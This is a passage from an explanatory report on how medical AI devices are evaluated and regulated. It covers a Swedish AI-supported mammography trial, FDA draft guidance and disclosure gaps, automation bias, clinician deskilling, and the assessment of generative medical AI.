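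Silent running gives a hospital a realistic estimate of how many alerts to expect and how many would be correct. It can't show whether patients would do better with the alerts, because nobody acts on them. Wong and colleagues didn't measure this either, and their study wasn't designed to determine whether the model reduces deaths.

### A trial with 106,000 women

A randomized trial can answer that kind of question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them look for cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive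 AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they narrowly succeeded. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), though the trial was not designed to test that difference.

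Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). False alarms did not increase. Few medical models have evidence this good.

The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two random groups of this size should have had almost the same number of cancers, so unless the difference is due to chance, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never, without AI. Finding a dangerous cancer two years earlier may save a life, and finding one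 that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment, but both raise sensitivity. Researchers would need longer follow-up, ideally including deaths, to tell them apart.

Even so, the trial could measure things that a test set can't. It could test the whole procedure, including whether radiologists noticed what the software had marked and whether a single reader was enough. It could also follow up when the software and the radiologists disagreed. If a model flags an old mammogram that two radiologists had cleared without a biopsy, an evaluator may count a real cancer as a false alarm. In a trial, the radiologist can call the woman back and find out whether she has cancer. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that healthier patients or better scanners in one group explain the results.

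The result still applies to only one version of the software, in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A clinic that normally uses one would need a different comparison.

### What the FDA asks for

Manufacturers can often sell an AI device in the United States without a trial of this kind. Under the route known as 510(k), they have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which need not use AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year, sets out the evidence that the agency would like to see:

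| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Test sites | Test on patients from different sites than the training data, for example at least three sites in different parts of the US |
| Independence | Keep the test data away from the developers and set the criteria for success in advance |
| Subgroups | Report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, among other factors |
| Uncertainty | Describe how uncertain the device's outputs are, and how uncertain the diagnoses used to judge them are |
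| Repeatability | Where feasible, check whether the output stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or uses another machine |
| Users | If a clinician makes the final decision, test the clinician and the device together |

The draft also includes an example model card and a recommendation that manufacturers using adversarial training or differential privacy explain how they deal with any loss of accuracy. The draft's recommendations address many of the failures seen in earlier models. For instance, testing at new sites might have revealed that the chest X-ray model was recognizing hospitals.

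Subgroup results may be very imprecise, because the FDA doesn't expect a manufacturer to include enough patients for a statistically reliable result in each subgroup unless it makes a specific claim about that group.

The guidance would not be binding even in its final version, and the FDA has been slow to finish it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

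The FDA's final guidance on changes to AI devices is dated 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025). A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time (Maynard Nexsen, *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*). For example, a company could plan to retrain its model every year on new scans to correct it as scanners and patients change. But two models trained in the same way can behave differently at a new hospital, so how well the plan works depends on the tests each new version has to pass.

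The FDA encourages manufacturers to track a device's performance after release, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, according to Malek, a lawyer. This performance is hard to measure because a device's mistakes can go unnoticed. If a model misses a cancer on a scan and the radiologist trusts the result, nobody orders the biopsy that would reveal the error, and the cancer may not be found for years.

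### What manufacturers and researchers disclose

A hospital checking the evidence for an AI device often finds that little of it is public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% did not state the study design and 95.5% gave no demographic information. Only six devices had results from a randomized trial.

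The FDA may have seen data that the summaries leave out, so a missing figure doesn't prove the manufacturer never measured it. But a hospital with many elderly patients can't tell from most of these summaries whether anyone tested the device on elderly people. All of these devices predate the draft guidance, which recommends fuller disclosure.

Academic researchers have a more detailed standard, TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024. It lists 27 items to report in any study that develops or tests a clinical prediction model. These include where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, both overall and in different groups. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. both followed the checklist, which is partly why readers can see how much their results depend on which patients they excluded and how they defined sepsis.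 The checklist covers reporting rather than quality, so a study of a useless model can still meet every item.

### The clinician as part of the system

Most medical models only advise, and a clinician can accept or reject the advice. In principle the clinician catches the model's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong:

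| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. A team's accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. Based on these figures, the least experienced radiologists would be correct about 74% of the time if 90% of the suggestions were right, but about 62% of the time if the model got worse at a new hospital and only 70% were right. In the 2026 experiment with a language model, physicians also changed many correct answers to wrong ones, especially when the model cited a source.

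Staff can also trust a model too little and ignore its alerts. At Michigan, 87% of the patients flagged by the new sepsis model did not have sepsis, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually be right, but the few patients who did have sepsis would go untreated. Wong and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse or a team review the alerts to identify the true cases. A hospital should count the staff time this takes as part of the model's cost.

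Studies that compare clinicians with and without a device can measure both mistakes only if they include enough cases in which the device is wrong. If a device is right 95% of the time, a study with 100 cases will contain only about five of its errors. Evaluators can add more cases that the device gets wrong, as long as they report the results for right and wrong advice separately, because a combined average would make the device look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

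Clinicians may also lose skill if they use a model for a long time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. But a loss of skill is plausible, and it would matter whenever the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

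Dependence on AI would also distort later trials. If doctors who depend on AI serve as the control group without it, they will do worse than they once did, and the software will seem more helpful than it is. A trial can avoid this by recording how well the doctors performed before they ever used the software.

### Devices that write their answers

A program that summarizes medical records or answers patients' questions doesn't sort people into flagged and unflagged groups, so sensitivity and AUROC don't obviously apply to it. Two good answers can use different words, and the program may answer the same question differently the next day. According to MedTech Dive, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

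One way to score a model's answers to medical questions is to have clinicians write a checklist for each question. For a man with sudden chest pain, a good answer might have to tell him to call an ambulance, mention other warning signs and avoid inventing facts about his medical history. But the total score can be misleading. On a checklist of ten equally weighted points, an answer that covers nine minor ones but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance would score 90%, so evaluators should count dangerous errors separately. They should also ask each question several times and in different words, because the model may answer well once and badly the next time.

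The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI devices that is closer to the way doctors qualify. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the agency says these devices may carry risks that traditional software and other AI devices do not (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten summarizes the proposed "competency assessment" as benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA would ask for more evidence when a device has more influence on a patient's care or acts with less human supervision.

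Passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. The exam covers only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but examiners know from long experience what a doctor's pass implies about the rest. A model can pass the same exam and still fail on a question that any doctor would find easy, or it may have seen the exam questions in training. The clinical stage is therefore likely to be better evidence than the exam, particularly if clinicians check every answer at first and the device is given more independence only as its record improves.

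Many generative devices depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may control. If that company changes its model, the device's answers could change even though the device's manufacturer has changed nothing. According to Katten, the FDA suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own product.

None of this is required yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.
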